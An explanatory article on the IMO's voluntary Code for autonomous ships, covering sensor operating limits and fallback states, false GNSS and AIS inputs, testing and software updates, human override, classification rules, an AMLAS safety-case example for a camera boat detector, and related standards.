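The developer and the flag state (the country of registration) set the numerical requirements during approval, when they agree on evaluation criteria. These criteria must ensure the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The preliminary design should be clear enough to derive performance criteria that tests can verify. A ship could therefore have a strict detection threshold, but the threshold would be part of that ship's approval documents, and another ship could have a different one.

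### Look-out, sensor failure and operating limits

The adopted IMO text requires compliance with the collision regulations and has no separate look-out rule, so Rule 5 still applies, including its requirement to keep a look-out by hearing. Remote operators may keep the watch from a centre on shore, but the link to the ship must carry fog signals as well as pictures.

The Code distinguishes the limits of a single system (its operational design domain) from those of the whole ship (its operational envelope). Suppose a camera is approved for visibility of at least 2.5 miles, and fog reduces visibility to one mile. If the ship's envelope allows it to continue on radar at a lower speed, it is in a "degraded state". If heavy rain then hides small boats from the radar as well, the ship is outside its envelope and must enter a predefined fallback state, such as stopping or anchoring. If it cannot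 do that safely, its contingency plan applies.

The model form for describing a ship's operations lists visibility, wind, sea state and day or night as possible limits. It also includes a suggested traffic limit, "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", where the developer chooses the value of X.

Under the Code, each system should also detect whether it is still within its limits. A visibility sensor can do this for fog. Recognising an unfamiliar type of boat as outside those limits is much harder, because the detector may register only water. A missed boat is the more dangerous failure, since nothing triggers the fallback state.

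Backup systems are also required, and the risk assessment must consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. An assessment that only multiplied the separate failure rates of camera and radar would not satisfy this provision, because heavy rain can affect both.

### Cyber security and false signals

The IMO Code calls for ways to detect "cyber intrusion or interference" and to cut off a compromised remote operations centre. The ship then enters a fallback state until another secure centre, or a control position on board, can take over. These provisions mainly concern access to computers and communication links. A patch on another boat's hull or a false GNSS signal requires no such access, and the Code does not mention either by name.

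Testing is a better way to cover false inputs. Each ship needs a verification and validation plan that considers, among other things, "incorrect and unexpected inputs". A flag state could use this clause to require tests with false GNSS positions, false AIS reports and altered pictures, but another could accept a plan that tests only missing or garbled data.

The same committee session also addressed false AIS. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), ships may carry a newer radio system called VDES in place of AIS from 2028. VDES can authenticate messages, which should make it harder to invent or impersonate a ship. But authentication does not show that a position is true. A ship whose GNSS receiver accepts a false signal would still broadcast an authenticated false position, as would a tanker whose crew falsified its position.

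DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) reports that the IMO is also planning a separate, non-mandatory Maritime Cyber Code, with a working group due to meet in 2027.

### Testing and software updates

Under the Code, developers test in stages, from simulation and single components to the complete system. The Code recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial, but simulation may not replace full-scale testing. During the trials, a ship can sail under a provisional certificate that limits it to a stated area and period and requires extra safeguards. The Code does not set a number of test hours, encounters or foggy days, so a flag state could accept 50 test encounters or require 5,000.

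The Code is less clear about software updates. It calls for an additional survey after major modifications, including updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. A retrained detector could be compatible, secure and stable and still miss boats that the old one found. A flag state can insist on a new detection test, because the list of modifications is not exhaustive and other clauses require testing throughout the software's life. The mandatory version would be better if it listed detection performance.

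The ship also has to store its operating data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. This should help investigators after an accident, but 30 days is too short for measuring rare conditions. A ship that spends 2% of its time in dense fog would have only about 14 hours of fog in its records, unless the operator keeps them for longer.

### A person who can take over

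Every ship under the IMO Code has a human master, who may work on shore if nobody is on board. The controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and immediately effective. Operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over, but the Code does not specify a number of minutes.

The time an operator has to intervene depends on how early the system detects a hazard. If it detects a boat at half a mile, a ship at 15 knots has two minutes left. An operator supervising several ships might spend most of that time working out what the alarm is about. If the system misses the boat, there may be no alarm at all. An override therefore protects well against a bad manoeuvre that the operator can see developing, but much less well against a missed detection.

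Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, questions whether a function can be fully autonomous if people must always oversee it. She analysed the draft because she had no access to the final text, but the adopted version has the same tension. It defines autonomous systems as acting without human intervention, yet requires operators always to be ready to take over. She also argues that the rules on minimum crewing add to the contradiction, but this argument is weaker now because the adopted text allows remote operators to fill the required crew positions.

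Developers may argue that an object detector need not be very reliable because a person is watching. That argument is sound only if they test how often and how quickly the person notices a boat that the software has missed.

### From voluntary to mandatory rules

The IMO plans to develop a mandatory code from 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported an earlier plan to bring the code into force on 1 January 2028, four years sooner. DNV describes 2032 as the earliest date, which the committee may need to revisit.

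Until then, an "experience-building phase" is meant to collect data from ships that use the voluntary Code. The May session produced a draft framework for this phase, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. The next session, in December 2026, is due to continue this work, and the U.S. Coast Guard expects it to finalise the framework.

### What classification societies ask for

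Flag states can authorise classification societies to issue the Code's certificates, so these societies are likely to examine much of the evidence. IACS (2026), the association of twelve leading societies, acknowledges in a position paper that autonomous shipping needs better technical requirements.

DNV, ABS and ClassNK already have documents on autonomous ships. All three start from a description of the intended operation and a risk assessment, and expect tests of the system before and after installation. DNV's class notations identify which functions are automated and how much control people keep. ABS has separate notations for autonomous and remote-control functions, while ClassNK organises its guidelines by stage, from a system's concept to its use on board.

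Under DNV's recommended practice for AI, the developer makes claims about a system and supports each one with evidence. The ABS guidance notes discussed earlier call for comparing simulators with real measurements. ClassNK's recent guidelines are narrower and deal with detecting GNSS interference.

These approaches mainly govern how a developer builds and documents the evidence. A classification society may well demand a specific detection rate for a particular ship, but usually only the developer, the society and the flag state see the project documents, so outsiders can't easily check whether two societies would accept the same camera.

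### Tracing one claim to its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for making this argument for learned software. It has six stages, and each adds claims and evidence to the argument. The table applies the stages to an invented example, a ship that must avoid boats at least 6 m long by day.

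| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The ship can avoid a boat if it detects the boat at half a mile or more | Simulations and turning trials at 15 knots |
| Safety requirements | The camera has to detect at least 95% of such boats by then, in visibility of 2 miles or more | Risk assessment showing how radar covers the other 5% |
| Data | The images represent the boats, light and weather on the route | Number of images for each condition, and checks of the labels |
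| Model training | The chosen detector suits the requirement | Comparison of models on development images |
| Verification | The detector reaches 95% on boats it has not seen before | Independent recordings with known distances |
| Deployment | It does equally well on the ship | Trials with a hired boat, then records of late detections in service |

An assessor can follow this chain in either direction. For example, the proof of the 95% requirement depends on the verification recordings. If the detector finds the boat in time in each of 59 independent encounters, the claim holds with 95% confidence. If it fails once, the test needs 93 encounters, and if it fails twice, 124. The developer has to set the number of encounters in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes it too easy to pass.

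The chain also shows where the argument could fail. Sixty recordings of the same fishing boat do not amount to tests on 60 independent boats. The radar may miss the same wooden boats as the camera and so fail to cover the remaining 5%. A good score on a benchmark such as SeaShips-C would help justify the choice of detector but not prove the 95% claim, because its images don't include distances.

The 95% figure comes from the risk assessment for the whole ship, not from AMLAS. If the developer sets it too low, the safety argument can be sound in every other respect and the detector can still be unsafe. The main advantage of AMLAS is that the developer must write the figure down, so others can challenge it.

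### Functional safety standards and the EU AI Act

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and it defines four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level allows between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours, and the highest allows between one per 100 million hours and one per billion hours.

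These rates apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels. These methods suit conventional programs, in which an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network has no line of code for recognising a kayak, so a code review can find faults in the surrounding program but cannot show which boats the network will miss.

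ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing functional safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A camera detector probably belongs in the second class if developers can test it thoroughly within narrow limits, and otherwise in the third. The report also discusses using a conventional system to supervise the AI. On a ship, a simple radar alarm could do this for detecting large vessels, but not for small boats with weak echoes.

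The IMO Code refers to IEC 61508 in its footnotes on risk assessment and software. None of the standards listed there deals specifically with machine learning, so a developer could follow them all and still have little evidence about the detector itself.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, adopted in 2024, do not apply directly to products under the EU's Marine Equipment Directive, which covers equipment that international rules require ships to carry and governments to approve. Instead, when the European Commission works on future specifications and test standards under the directive, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cyber security. The Act will therefore probably have little effect on a learned camera detector until the IMO or a standards body writes a specific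 test for one.

### Flexible rules and comparable approvals

There is a strong case for goal-based rules for equipment. A rule written around visible-light cameras could hold back thermal cameras or sensors not yet invented. Ships also differ too much for a single required detection distance. A ferry on a 100 m canal crossing doesn't need a camera that detects boats at 3.4 miles, while a fast container ship may need a longer range than that. A fixed test also encourages developers to train for the test, which would be a bigger problem for learned software than for radar.

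The objection is that approvals tell outsiders little if each has its own criteria. One ship might have to detect 80% of small boats at half a mile and another 95% at one mile, yet both would carry the same certificate. The record attached to the certificate lists environmental and geographical limits but has no field for detection performance. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) says states may interpret and apply the Code differently. An owner could then register a ship wherever approval is easiest. The Code limits this somewhat, because a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag and the new state has to satisfy itself that the ship complies.

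This objection seems right for detection, but it does not require a single pass mark for all ships. The radar standard, for example, requires manufacturers to report performance in rain of 4 and 16 mm/h, measured against a common target, but sets no minimum distance for those conditions. A camera standard could likewise require manufacturers to report false alarms per hour and detection distances for a few types of boat at fixed levels of visibility, by day and by night. Each flag state could still decide what a particular route needs, and anyone could compare the results.

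The experience-building phase would be a good time to try this, since DNV reports that the phase will cover data formats and data access. But the IMO doesn't have to complete the phase before adopting the mandatory code, so it could make the rules binding before it has comparable figures for detection in fog.
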